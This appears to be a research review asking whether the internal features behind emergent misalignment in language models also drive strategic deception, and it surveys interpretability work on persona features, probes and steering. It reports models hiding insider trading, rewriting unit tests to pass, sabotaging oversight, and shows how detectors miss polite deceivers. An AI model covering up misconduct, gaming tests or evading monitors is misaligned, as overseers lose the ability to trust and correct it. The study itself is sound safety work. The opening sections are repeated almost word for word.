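# Does strategic deception in language models activate the same internal features as overt misalignment?

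## What is being compared, and what would count as a match?

Emergent misalignment is broad malicious behaviour that appears in a language model after fine-tuning (a further, shorter round of training) on a narrow set of bad examples, such as wrong medical advice or computer code with security holes. Researchers have found features inside such models, which are patterns in the numbers a model computes, that become more active as the bad behaviour increases and help to cause it. Strategic deception is a different failure, in which a model misleads someone because doing so serves a goal. It is not yet known whether the same features are active during strategic deception. Developers hope to use the features as an early warning, but if they respond only to open malice, the warning would miss a model that hides its misbehaviour.

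OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives an example of open malice. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on incorrect car maintenance advice, then gave it an unrelated request from a user who wanted ten ideas for making money fast. The original model had suggested freelance work and selling valuables, but the fine-tuned model's first suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

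Strategic deception can be harder to notice than overt misalignment. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of deception in language models, lists a 2023 experiment by Scheurer and colleagues in which a model under pressure engaged in insider trading and then covered it up. A cover-up works only if the account that reaches the user sounds ordinary and helpful, so someone who read only that account would have no reason to object to it.

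### Open malice and deception with a purpose

The bank robbery answer is overt misalignment, meaning harmful or malicious behaviour that is plain from the output. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) use a fairly strict definition in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the technical paper behind the car-advice case. An answer counts as misaligned if it shows an intent to harm or control people, or if it encourages something illegal or unethical, but not if it merely voices a wish for more power. They gave each model 44 prompts and had a second model grade the answers against a rubric. The grade depends on the text of the answer, so a successful cover story would pass as aligned.

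Overtly misaligned models also lie, which complicates the comparison. I think the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz drew the right distinction in *On Emergent Misalignment* when he described the evil of these models as not strategic: they deceive because that is what an evil character does, not because they are trying to fool anyone.

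## What is being compared, and what would count as a match?

Emergent misalignment is broad malicious behaviour that appears in a language model after fine-tuning (a further, shorter round of training) on a narrow set of bad examples, such as wrong medical advice or code with security holes. Researchers found internal features in such models (patterns in the numbers a model computes) that rise along with the bad behaviour and help cause it. Strategic deception is a different failure, in which a model misleads someone to serve a goal. It is not yet known whether it involves the same features. The answer matters because developers hope to use these features as an early warning, and a warning that responds only to open malice would miss a model that misbehaves quietly.

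OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives an example of overt misalignment. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, a chat model, on incorrect advice about car maintenance, then gave it an unrelated request for ten ways to make money fast. The original model had suggested freelance work and selling valuables, but the fine-tuned model began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

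Quiet misconduct looks different from overt misalignment. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of deception in language models, lists a 2023 experiment by Scheurer and colleagues in which a model under pressure engaged in insider trading and then covered it up. A cover-up works only if the account that reaches the user sounds ordinary and helpful, so someone who read only that account would have no reason to object to it.

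### Open malice and deception with a purpose

The bank robbery answer is an example of overt misalignment, meaning harmful or malicious behaviour that is plain from the output. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the technical paper behind the car-advice case, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) use a fairly strict definition. An answer counts as misaligned if it shows an intent to harm or control people or encourages something illegal or unethical, but not if it merely voices a wish for more power. They gave each model 44 prompts and had a second model grade the answers against a rubric. The grade depends on the text of the answer, so a successful cover story would be graded as aligned.

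Overtly misaligned models also lie, which complicates the comparison with strategic deception. In *On Emergent Misalignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that their evil is not strategic. He thinks they deceive because that is what an evil character does, and are not really trying to fool anyone. If he is right, the two behaviours have to be distinguished by the purpose of the lies, since both involve lying.

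Shi and colleagues count as deception any output that systematically creates or maintains false beliefs, whatever produced it, and then place each case on a spectrum from behavioural to strategic. In their example, a chatbot tells a user there is strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety with some supplement. The model may lack the facts and produce a plausible sentence, or it may hold mixed evidence but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. The same sentence is strategic deception only if the model has an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the user's false belief serves.

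They call a case strategic only if there is evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the recipient as a way to advance it, and selects the misleading output for that reason. This evidence is functional, meaning it concerns what the system does, not whether it has human-like intentions. These conditions exclude plain error and confabulation (more often called hallucination), where a model fills a gap by fluently making something up, such as a reference to a paper that does not exist.

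Instructed lying is harder to classify. A model told to answer a quiz falsely may well represent the right answer internally and still give a wrong one. But it can follow the instruction without working out what anyone will come to believe, or what that belief would achieve. Instructed lies are easy to produce in bulk, but using them as examples of strategic deception would change the question being studied.

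Strategic deception also does not require a falsehood. Shi and colleagues include omissions and true statements whose framing misleads. Researchers can often recognize strategic cases by their sensitivity to incentives. If a model gives misleading answers only when it has an incentive to, error is a poor explanation. Researchers can also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before answering. Measurements of the model's internals can provide evidence too, but using them risks circularity. A researcher who has used a "deception feature" to classify a case as strategic cannot then report that feature's activity as a discovery.

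Shi and colleagues predict that a strategic deceiver should internally represent what the recipient believes and how useful it would be to distort that belief. A model that is merely mistaken has no use for these representations. The prediction distinguishes deception from error, and a deceiver could fit it with or without any of the features of open malice.

### How researchers read and change a model's internals

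As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). In Gemma 2-2B, a small open model from Google, an activation has 2,304 entries and can be pictured as a point in a space of 2,304 dimensions. A direction is a fixed pattern in those numbers, written as a list of the same length. Multiplying an activation h and a direction w entry by entry and adding up the results gives w·h, which measures how strongly the activation expresses the direction.

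The simplest way to find a direction for a concept is to take the average activation on texts that show the concept (μ₁) and subtract the average on texts that do not (μ₀). Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, write this mean difference as Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀. A persona vector is a mean difference for a character trait, such as evil.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns, without labels, to reconstruct a model's activations from a very large set of parts, only a few of which are active at a time. Each part is called a feature, or latent, and has its own direction. People try to interpret a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active, so its name is a human judgement.

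A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a state such as deception. A linear probe is a direction w, and its score for an activation h is w·h. Researchers usually evaluate a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. AUROC measures only ranking, so a detector with a high AUROC still needs a threshold, and it may raise many false alarms at a given threshold.

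Steering tests whether a direction causes a behaviour. Researchers add a multiple of the direction to the model's activations as it runs, or subtract one, and check whether the behaviour changes. Sadeghi and Becker replace the activation h with h + a‖h‖w, where w is the direction, a sets the strength and ‖h‖ is the length of h.

Cosine measures how close two directions are, from 1 (identical) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). In spaces this large, almost all pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical size of the cosine between two unrelated directions in Gemma 2-2B at 1/√2304, or about 0.02. A cosine of 0.12 is therefore about six times the chance level, but the two directions are still about 83 degrees apart.

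### The shared-axis argument

Some of the interest in the question comes from a hopeful reading of emergent misalignment. Jan Betley, Evans and others published the original paper in February 2025 (Evans 2025, *Emergent Misalignment*, talk). Mowshowitz collected reactions the week it appeared, including one from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Yudkowsky called the result possibly the best AI news of the year so far.

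Yudkowsky thought that good things inside the model, including secure code, were "getting tangled up with each other as a central preference vector". On his account, a model retrained to write insecure code turns evil elsewhere because the retraining affects a central distinction between good and evil. A commenter called Gallabytes described this more simply as a good basin and a bad basin, with everything correlated at least for now. Maxwell Tabarrok concluded that good behaviour should be easier to enforce, since training for it in specific circumstances would carry over to the rest.

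Applied to deception, the argument is that if honesty lies on the same axis as other good traits, a model that learned to deceive would move towards the bad end in general, and people would notice. Yudkowsky's remark does not include the claim that people would notice, which requires the further assumption that a model's badness is visible in its behaviour. A model with a reason to hide its conduct could be far towards the bad end of the axis and still write courteous answers.

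Yudkowsky called his reading extremely speculative, expected the correlation between good behaviors to break down in much more capable systems, and warned against overstating small signs of hope. The website for his book with Nate Soares explains the doubts more fully, under the heading *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*. It still describes the result as a minor positive, but cautions that a "goodness" direction may only correlate with real goodness, for instance by giving too much weight to social consensus. It also points out that a model can have a concept of goodness without being driven by it. This second doubt matters more for deception, because a deceiver needs a good understanding of how a well-behaved model would sound.

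Experiments also cast doubt on whether overt misalignment has a single axis. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) extracted misalignment directions from models they had fine-tuned on different data. In a Qwen model, the directions from bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences had an average cosine similarity of +0.80. When they rewrote the aesthetic preferences as code without changing the content, the cosine similarity with the medical direction fell to −0.12.

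They then took an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction cut the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in a sister model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%. This is one intervention on one model, but it gives a useful baseline for comparing overt misalignment with deception. If two kinds of training can both produce overt misalignment without producing a shared direction, then a low cosine similarity between the directions for overt misalignment and deception is weak evidence that deception is a special case.

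### Four tests of "the same feature"

A claim that both behaviours involve the same feature could mean any of the following:

- The feature is active in both.
- The direction for one lies close to the direction for the other.
- Steering along the direction changes both.
- A detector trained on one recognises the other.

Work on simpler behaviours shows that an internal feature can track a distinction without controlling the model's behaviour. Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma 2-2B about real places and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From the fifth layer on, a probe distinguished the two perfectly (AUROC 1.000). One autoencoder feature fired on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but amplifying it up to fifty times did not make the model decline to answer more often. The mean-difference direction was also a perfect detector, but adding it made the model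 invent more.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) helps explain such failures. In Gemma 2 models, it distinguishes features that track the input from features that shape the output. Steering worked much better with features that shape the output, and worked poorly with those that track the input, even when they looked relevant. In a deception study, a feature that tracks talk of crime may be active during an insider trade because insider trading is the topic, but play no part in the decision to hide the trade.

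The best directions for detection and steering can also differ for a mathematical reason. A good probe must separate the two classes, so it gives little weight to directions along which examples of the same class vary a lot. In the textbook case the best probe is w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference between the class means and Σ records how examples vary within each class. Steering doesn't have to separate the classes, and tends to work better near Δμ itself. Sadeghi and Becker tested this for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, comparing directions with equal side effects on unrelated text. The best probe was not the best steering direction for either concept in any of the models, and the pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

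Because Σ comes from the training examples, two probes can differ even when the underlying difference between classes is identical. In a toy case with two numbers instead of thousands, the class means differ by 1 in each number in both data sets. In data set A, the variance within a class is 1 for the first number and 9 for the second. In data set B, these variances are swapped. The best probe for A weights the numbers 9 to 1 and the best probe for B weights them 1 to 9, which gives a cosine of 0.22. If the values are normally distributed, A's probe has an AUROC of 0.77 on A and 0.60 on B. A researcher who saw only those figures might conclude that the two data sets involve different features.

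In real models, Galeone and colleagues found two directions that both separated real from invented places almost perfectly, yet had a cosine of only 0.11. So a low cosine does not show that two detectors respond to different things, nor does a failed transfer show that nothing is shared. A probe may also transfer successfully only because it picks up a tone or subject that both sets of examples happen to have in common.

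Steering comes closest to testing causation, but steering too strongly can damage a model in many ways at once, which is why Wang and colleagues kept incoherent answers to at most 10%. Even without such damage, steering a model towards a villainous character may well produce both threats and lies, since villains do both, and that would show only that the feature is enough to cause lies. A more informative experiment is to remove the feature while a model is deceiving for its own ends and see whether the deception stops.

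### A lasting change and a passing episode

The two behaviours also call for different measurements. The toxic persona latent is the feature that most strongly controls emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues found it by model diffing, which compares a model's internals before and after fine-tuning. They ran both versions on the same 44 prompts, averaged each feature's activity, and subtracted the "before" average from the "after" average to measure the overall difference between the two models. The features with the largest increases became candidates for steering.

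A model's weights (the numbers learned in training) don't change when it deceives. The natural comparison is therefore to take the model's internal activity while it deceives and subtract the same model's activity while it is honest in a similar situation.

These two subtractions can pick out different features. Fine-tuning might raise a feature's activation slightly on almost every prompt, enough to rank it near the top, without the feature ever peaking during a lie. Another feature might reach 10 on five tokens of a 500-token answer and stay at zero on the rest. Its average would be only 0.1, so model diffing could easily miss it. The choice of prompts also matters. The 44 prompts cover topics like health, political opinions and what the model would do as ruler of the world. They invite malicious answers, but few give the model anything to gain by misleading.

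Selecting features by hand can have the opposite effect. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) took the 200 features with the largest increases in each domain, then curated them by their written explanations, prioritizing jailbreaks, toxic content and manipulative or deceptive language, among other themes. Deception-related features therefore appear in the resulting list partly because of the curation, though curating this way is sensible if the aim is to find features worth steering.

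The boundary between a permanent change to a model and a temporary episode is not perfectly sharp. Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Mowshowitz recounts that these models were misaligned only when the trigger was present, even though the change to their weights was permanent.

Still, how a model comes to behave badly seems to matter. Li and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with unmodified models under a standing instruction to act evil. Both gave openly evil answers. The fine-tuned models gave more evil answers to prompts that were closer to the training data, as measured in the original model's activations. The rank correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.75 across four models. Under the evil instruction, it averaged −0.08 and ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 in individual models. These results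 suggest that fine-tuning and context can produce similar-looking behaviour in different ways, though they don't identify which features were active. A model that deceives because its task gives it a reason to may never have been trained on bad examples, so a feature found by comparing fine-tuned models may not be active in it.

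## What are the internal features of overt misalignment, and what do they respond to?

Wang and colleagues conducted the most detailed search for these features, in GPT-4o. They first trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the model's middle layer. They used text from GPT-4o's pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary writing, because they suspected that whatever makes the effects of narrow training spread so widely forms at that stage, before the model is trained as an assistant.

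### From 2.1 million features to ten

Researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on sets of about 6,000 requests and answers. The sets included bad legal advice, bad health advice and insecure code, and each had a counterpart with correct answers. The researchers then used model diffing on 44 evaluation prompts to measure how much fine-tuning raised each feature's activation. They ranked the features by their average rise across nine misaligned models and kept the top 1,000, fewer than one in 2,000, as candidates.

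A feature's activation can rise without causing misalignment, so the researchers steered the original GPT-4o with each candidate feature at a fixed strength and graded the answers. For the features that produced the most misalignment, they then adjusted the strength one feature at a time to keep the answers coherent. Ten features remained. Subtracting these directions from the misaligned models made those models behave better, so both adding and subtracting the features provided evidence of causation.

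Features are numbered by the size of their rise, largest first. The toxic persona latent is #10, and #573 made the final list while hundreds of features with larger rises did not. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* similarly reports that, in four smaller models, the size of a feature's rise did not correlate with its effect under steering. A list of features that rise during a behaviour, including deception, is therefore a poor guide to what drives it.

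| Feature | Name | Texts on which it is most active |
|---|---|---|
| #10 | Toxic persona | Toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships |
| #89 | Sarcastic advice | Satirical bad advice that encourages reckless or unethical schemes |
| #31 | Sarcasm/satire | Reported speech with a sarcastic or satirical tone |
| #55 | Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic fan fiction and comic question-and-answer banter |
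| #340 | "What not to do" | Sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense |
| #274 | Conflict in fiction | Fan fiction from many pop-culture franchises |
| #401 | Miscellaneous fiction and narration | Writing of mixed genres |
| #249 | Understatement | Fictional narratives that play down how serious something is |
| #269 | Scathing review | Snide reviews of entertainment and other experiences |
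| #573 | First-person narrative | Reflective first-person prose and dialogue |

### Characters and sarcasm

In pre-training text, the toxic persona latent is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. In chat logs, it is strongly active on jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules), especially those that ask the model to play a character. Steering GPT-4o with this latent produces answers in the style of a comic-book villain. Like many of the ten latents, it stays active over long stretches of text and doesn't depend on particular words. Wang and colleagues therefore interpret it as representing a kind of character.

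Their explanation of emergent misalignment follows from this. A model learns many characters in pre-training, some of them nasty. When someone fine-tunes it on bad advice, making a nasty character more active raises the probability of the bad answers and so reduces the training error. The character's other habits then show up in answers to unrelated questions.

Reasoning models provide some support. The researchers trained o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning, by rewarding incorrect answers. The model received only a score, so it had no example answers from which to copy villainous behavior. The retrained models still became misaligned, and some of their reasoning mentioned a "bad boy persona" or DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a character from well-known jailbreaks.

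The large amount of sarcasm in the list makes sense because a satirist who recommends a terrible idea writes much the same words as a bad adviser. But unlike a lie, sarcasm works only if the reader sees through it, so features for sarcasm might have little to do with deliberate deceit. The evidence is a bit mixed, since the vocabulary most closely aligned with #31 includes "fake" and "pretend", which fit both sarcasm and deceit.

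None of the ten feature names refers to deceiving someone for gain. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o has no such feature, because the search kept only features that made the answers look malicious to a grader. It would have missed a feature that made GPT-4o mislead people politely.

### What the toxic persona latent can detect

Wang and colleagues found that the change in feature #10's average activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one among the fine-tuned GPT-4o models they examined. A single prompt was enough to get the same separation. They had chosen the feature partly because its activity rose in models like these, which makes the result less impressive. However, comparing the original model with just one misaligned model identified the same leading features, so the choice did not depend on seeing all the models first.

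When model diffing used only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that rose most. Someone could in principle notice these features without knowing in advance what misbehaviour to test for, but would still need to test the behaviour to confirm that the features cause it.

The hope that the toxic persona latent could give early warning of misalignment rests mostly on another experiment, which mixed good and bad training examples. Misalignment became visible at about 75% bad data when the bad examples were insecure code, and at about 25% when they were subtly wrong health advice. The latent's activation had already risen substantially at 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero. It also rose in a GPT-4o model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and scored zero for misalignment on the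 44 prompts.

So the latent can be more active in a model whose answers all look acceptable, but this doesn't mean it detects concealment. A model trained on 5% bad examples may have shifted slightly towards a nasty character without concealing anything, and the latent would be slightly more active in that case too.

### Why even overt misalignment is not one feature

The ten features had different effects on other kinds of misconduct, which were graded separately. Steering GPT-4o with only the toxic persona latent, the feature that best controls open malice, increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors. Steering with the sarcasm/satire feature, #31, increased factual errors. A single misalignment score hides this difference. The factual-error results don't show whether either feature affects deliberate lying, because the evaluation counted wrong answers without checking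 whether they served a goal.

The fine-tuned models differed too. No model's pattern of misconduct matched the effect of any one feature, and training on insecure code produced the most distinctive pattern. Models trained on obviously wrong advice showed higher activity in sarcasm features and gave more absurd answers. Models trained on subtly wrong advice were less likely to recommend crimes or say absurd things, and they showed higher activity in #249, the feature for understatement.

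Of the ten features, #249 is probably the closest to quiet misconduct. Playing down a danger is a common way to mislead, and the words most aligned with #249 include "harmless" and "ordinary". But the researchers found this feature in fictional narratives, and no one has shown that it helps a model choose what to conceal. They call the links between the ten features and particular behaviours suggestive and say their understanding is limited.

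### Features that fall

Bad-advice fine-tuning also makes some features less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, from December 2025, used the same autoencoder to study the 1,000 features whose activity fell most. Many of the features most effective at suppressing misalignment are active on advice, explanations and answers to questions, which is what GPT-4o normally produces.

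The feature with the largest fall, which the post calls the "assistant persona" feature, is most active at the marker that opens an assistant's reply. Steering misaligned models towards it reduced both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every model tested. Every other feature that restored good behaviour also made the answers less coherent.

Many of the features that best restored good behaviour had only a limited ability to cause misalignment when subtracted from the original GPT-4o. The toxic and sarcastic features could be used both to cause misalignment and to restore good behaviour. OpenAI concludes that they drive misalignment, while the assistant features protect against it.

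A model that switches to a villain's voice has to stop sounding like an assistant, so it makes sense that the two changes happen together. But a strategically deceptive model is more likely to be trusted if it keeps sounding like the usual assistant, so the assistant persona feature might not fall at all. OpenAI did not test this prediction.

### Persona vectors

Wang and colleagues let an autoencoder divide up the activations and then worked out what the pieces meant. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) starts with a description of a trait, such as evil. An automated pipeline writes prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite, then collects the model's responses. The persona vector is the mean difference between the two groups, a definition that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also gives. For evil it is

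v = (1/n) Σ h(evil response) − (1/m) Σ h(other response),

where h is the activation at one layer, averaged over a response, and n and m are the numbers of responses in the two groups. Projecting a new activation onto v gives a score for how evil the model's current state is.

In two open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, adding the evil vector made the model talk about unethical acts. The vector was also active before an evil response began, so its activity predicted how the model would answer. Anthropic tested this with system prompts (standing instructions given before the conversation) that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, so most of the variation came from telling the model how to behave. Predicting that a model will follow an instruction to be evil is easier than predicting that a model with ordinary instructions will secretly act against them.

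Anthropic also used persona vectors to predict which traits a model would pick up from its training data. Measuring how strongly each data set activated the vectors gave fairly good predictions. One data set contained only wrong answers to maths problems, yet a model trained on it became more evil, more sycophantic (inclined to flatter the user) and more prone to making things up. The method also flagged harmful examples that a language model judge had missed.

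The main traits were evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with further experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. Deception was not among them, though sycophancy comes closest, since a sycophantic model may tell users what they want to hear. The evil vector is also limited because making it requires responses that someone can sort into evil and not evil. It therefore represents evil that is visible in the text, and a successful lie might be wrongly sorted as not evil.

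### Is there one direction for misalignment?

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, looked for a direction that different misaligned models share. According to Wang and colleagues, the method computes this direction as the mean difference between one misaligned model's activations on misaligned and on aligned answers. Adding the direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from many differently trained models made them more aligned. Li and colleagues report that cosine similarities between directions from different models were mostly above 0.8.

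*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) also found common structure when it traced the misalignment direction back to attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. It put each head's output from the fine-tuned model into the original model and measured the effect on the direction. Three of the five most important locations were the same in every fine-tuned model.

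Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found structure shared across subject areas before any fine-tuning. He gave Qwen2.5-14B the same response under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and one describing the speaker as carefully cautious, so the difference in activations reflected only who was supposed to be speaking. He did this in four subject areas and kept the four main directions of difference in each. These sets overlapped by 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.001 for random sets.

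He then fine-tuned the model while removing the shared directions from its activations. The rate of misaligned answers was 0.0%, compared with 27.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, and removing random directions made no difference. Adding the shared directions to the original model raised its misalignment to as much as 45.4%. But removing the shared directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, which may be why it didn't become broadly misaligned. All the results come from one model.

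Nadaf contrasted recklessness with caution, which is awkward for studying deception because a competent deceiver may be very cautious. If the features of emergent misalignment largely represent recklessness, they could be inactive during a careful cover-up, even though both behaviours are bad.

Researchers also dispute whether the shared direction extends beyond similar training sets. Li and colleagues found a cosine similarity of +0.77 between the directions from bad medical and risky financial advice in an Olmo model, but only −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. They argue that the earlier agreement arose because the data sets shared an advice-seeking format. Rewriting training sets in the other format also cut misalignment rates by an average of 52.5%. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also reports low similarity at every layer between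 misalignment directions from different subject areas.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical still. Its experiments repeatedly misaligned and realigned models, whose internal representations oscillated in both phases. It concludes that evidence for stable internal signatures is limited, and that some of the reported misalignment may reflect quirks of the data sets and evaluations.

Two models can share a feature even if the cosine similarity between their overall changes is low. Suppose fine-tuning raises one common feature by 1 in both models, and also raises a different feature by 3 in each. The total changes are then (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3), with a cosine similarity of 0.1. Something like this may explain how the toxic persona latent could rise in all the misaligned GPT-4o models while overall directions in Qwen and Olmo diverged. It doesn't explain why removing the insecure-code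 direction made Li's medical model worse. There currently seems to be good evidence for a direction shared among models trained on bad advice, but not for one shared by all overtly misaligned models.

### How much of it is deception?

A stronger link to deception appears in the abstract of *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, where Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues list deception and manipulation, jailbreak personas, and sarcasm among the features that misaligned fine-tuning amplifies. For two Gemma models, a Llama and a Qwen, they compared each misaligned version with one fine-tuned on good answers in the same field. This comparison excludes changes caused only by training on medicine, law or computer security.

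Most of the 200 features that rose furthest had nothing obvious to do with alignment. The researchers selected 126 promising features across the four models and steered with each, and 25 produced coherent misalignment. Only one, "Deceptive Entrapment Tactics" in Gemma 2, has a label explicitly about deception. It is active on texts about disguises, bait and luring people under false pretences.

It was also the weakest of that model's seven effective features. At its most effective steering strength, it made 7.08% of answers misaligned, while the strongest feature reached about 35%. Subtracting it from the misaligned medical model did not reduce misalignment (28.33% of answers, against 27.50% without steering), and subtracting it from the legal and security models made only a small difference.

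The evidence is stronger for manipulation. A Llama feature for language about gaslighting and abusive relationships had the third-largest rise after medical fine-tuning and the fifth-largest after legal fine-tuning. Adding it made 20.83% of answers misaligned, compared with 24.58% for Llama's most effective feature. Subtracting it from the misaligned medical model reduced the misalignment rate from 22.92% to 6.67%. It may well be related to GPT-4o's toxic persona latent, which is also active on text about dysfunctional relationships, but no one has compared the two directly.

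Including features for clandestine operations, infidelity, and the view that the end justifies the means would bring the total to a generous five of 25. Even this probably overstates the share, given how the researchers curated the features.

The other effective features resemble those in GPT-4o. The strongest, in Gemma 3, activates on attempts to jailbreak an assistant into an evil mode. Steering with it made 62.08% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the effective features, and found text about villains, domination, mockery and ways around restrictions. Many of the documents came from opinion blogs and fan pages about fictional characters.

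The creators of the training data had filtered out the overtly harmful answers, leaving only subtly harmful ones. Training on this plausible-looking bad advice, which could easily deceive a reader, still amplified features for sarcasm and evil characters.

We can infer little from these figures about how strongly a deception feature could affect deception itself, because the researchers scored each feature by the share of openly misaligned answers to eight questions. If steering with "Deceptive Entrapment Tactics" had made Gemma 2 smoother and more misleading, many of its answers could have passed as aligned. The experiment shows that explicit deception features play a small part in producing overt misalignment, but not whether the features of overt misalignment play a part in deception.

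### A new character, or damage to all of them?

The explanations so far assume that fine-tuning makes the model adopt a bad character. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that it also damages the model's ability to represent characters. They asked four models to answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 different people. As each person, the models answered each of 30 questions ten times, on a scale from 0 to 5.

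Models fine-tuned on insecure code gave more extreme and less consistent answers. Ratings of 0 or 5 rose from 19% of GPT-4o's answers to 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code, and to 48% after fine-tuning on secure code. When asked the same thing repeatedly, the insecure-code version gave ratings at least four points apart for 109 of 3,000 pairings of person and question. The secure-code version did this for two pairings and the original model for none.

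A model playing a villain could express strong opinions, but it should express them consistently. The conference version of *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* adds that insecure models without an assigned character gave ratings bunched near the top of the scale. Unmodified models playing toxic characters answered very differently. Incompetence is an unlikely explanation, since GPT-4o still made no mistakes on a lookup task with the same answer format.

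Costa and Vicente recorded activations in Qwen3-235B for 1,000 assigned characters and measured how many directions the activations varied along. They used the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance along one principal direction. The ratio equals k when the variance is spread evenly over k directions. The ratio was lower in the insecure model than in the original or the secure version, most clearly in the final layers.

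Much of the instability is not specific to misalignment. The paper's measure of consistency fell by an average of 75% after insecure fine-tuning, but also by 60% after secure fine-tuning. The internal measurements come from a single training run per condition. The paper suggests that collapse can happen alongside a shift to a darker character, which would be consistent with the steering results in GPT-4o.

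A model that has adopted a scheming character might keep up a false story, but one that can no longer hold a character steady would probably struggle to, because a cover story has to stay the same each time someone asks about it. To the extent that emergent misalignment is a collapse of character, features that rise with it may be signs of damage that a capable deceiver would not have.

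## Do these features rise in models that turn deceptive without turning openly malicious?

The most direct evidence comes from an appendix to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, in which Wang and colleagues studied models that had learned reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without doing what its designers wanted. In programming, the score often comes from unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code gives the right answers. A model can pass them by rewriting the tests instead of fixing its code. Doing so is dishonest but not openly malicious, so these models are well suited to the question.

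### Two models that learned to cheat

Researchers taught GPT-4o to cheat by fine-tuning it on 6,000 synthetic examples of code that modified the unit tests, skipped them or hard-coded the expected answers. They fine-tuned a comparison model on examples without cheating.

The other model, from the o3-mini family, learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different responses and training strengthens the ones that earn reward. Its grader failed to catch changes to the unit tests, and by the end of training the model was cheating about 80% of the time. A copy trained on the same kinds of task with a stricter grader almost never tried to cheat.

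All of these models scored 0% on the main misalignment test, the 44 prompts that invite malicious answers. The researchers suspected that cheating might lead to subtler problems, so they ran three more tests:

- **Tool deception.** The model gets a question that it could answer only with a tool it doesn't have. The test measures how often it confidently states an answer anyway.
- **Oversight sabotage.** The model gets a goal, such as making its own software run more efficiently, and an opportunity to remove safety checks that stand in the way.
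- **Invented facts.** The model gets questions about events that happened after its training data ends.

The cheating GPT-4o did substantially worse than its comparison model on tool deception, oversight sabotage and invented facts. The cheating o3-mini did worse on the first two, but not on invented facts. Tool deception rose during training under the lax grader and fell under the strict one. Both copies practised on the same kinds of problem, so the difference probably comes from what the graders rewarded.

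A model could score 0% on the main test and still have objectionable aims, since the test doesn't count a mere wish for power. Power-seeking, like cheating, doesn't have to look malicious, so a model that had become keen to gather influence could pass by answering the question about ruling the world with a list of sensible policies.

The score also depends on the starting model. Wang and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o without safety training, which gave misaligned answers 7% of the time before they fine-tuned it. Fine-tuning on cheating examples, or on harmless data written by humans, raised the rate, in some cases to three times the original level. Most of the bad answers were of kinds the model had given before, such as recommending suicide to someone who had asked for help with a personal problem. Since harmless data had a similar effect, the increase probably reflects the model's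 fragility more than the effect of learning to cheat.

### The toxic persona latent in the cheating model

The toxic persona latent was more active in the cheating GPT-4o than in its comparison model, though the increase was smaller than in models trained on bad advice or insecure code. So the feature that best controls open malice also rises in a model that has become more deceptive but does not test as malicious.

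Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the rise in the latent. The comparison model had also been fine-tuned, and the latent was not very active in models that the researchers fine-tuned on human-written data, even when that data was real code with security holes. Some of those models gave misaligned answers, though many of the answers were close to incoherent. So a model can give some answers that a grader calls misaligned without much of a rise in the latent.

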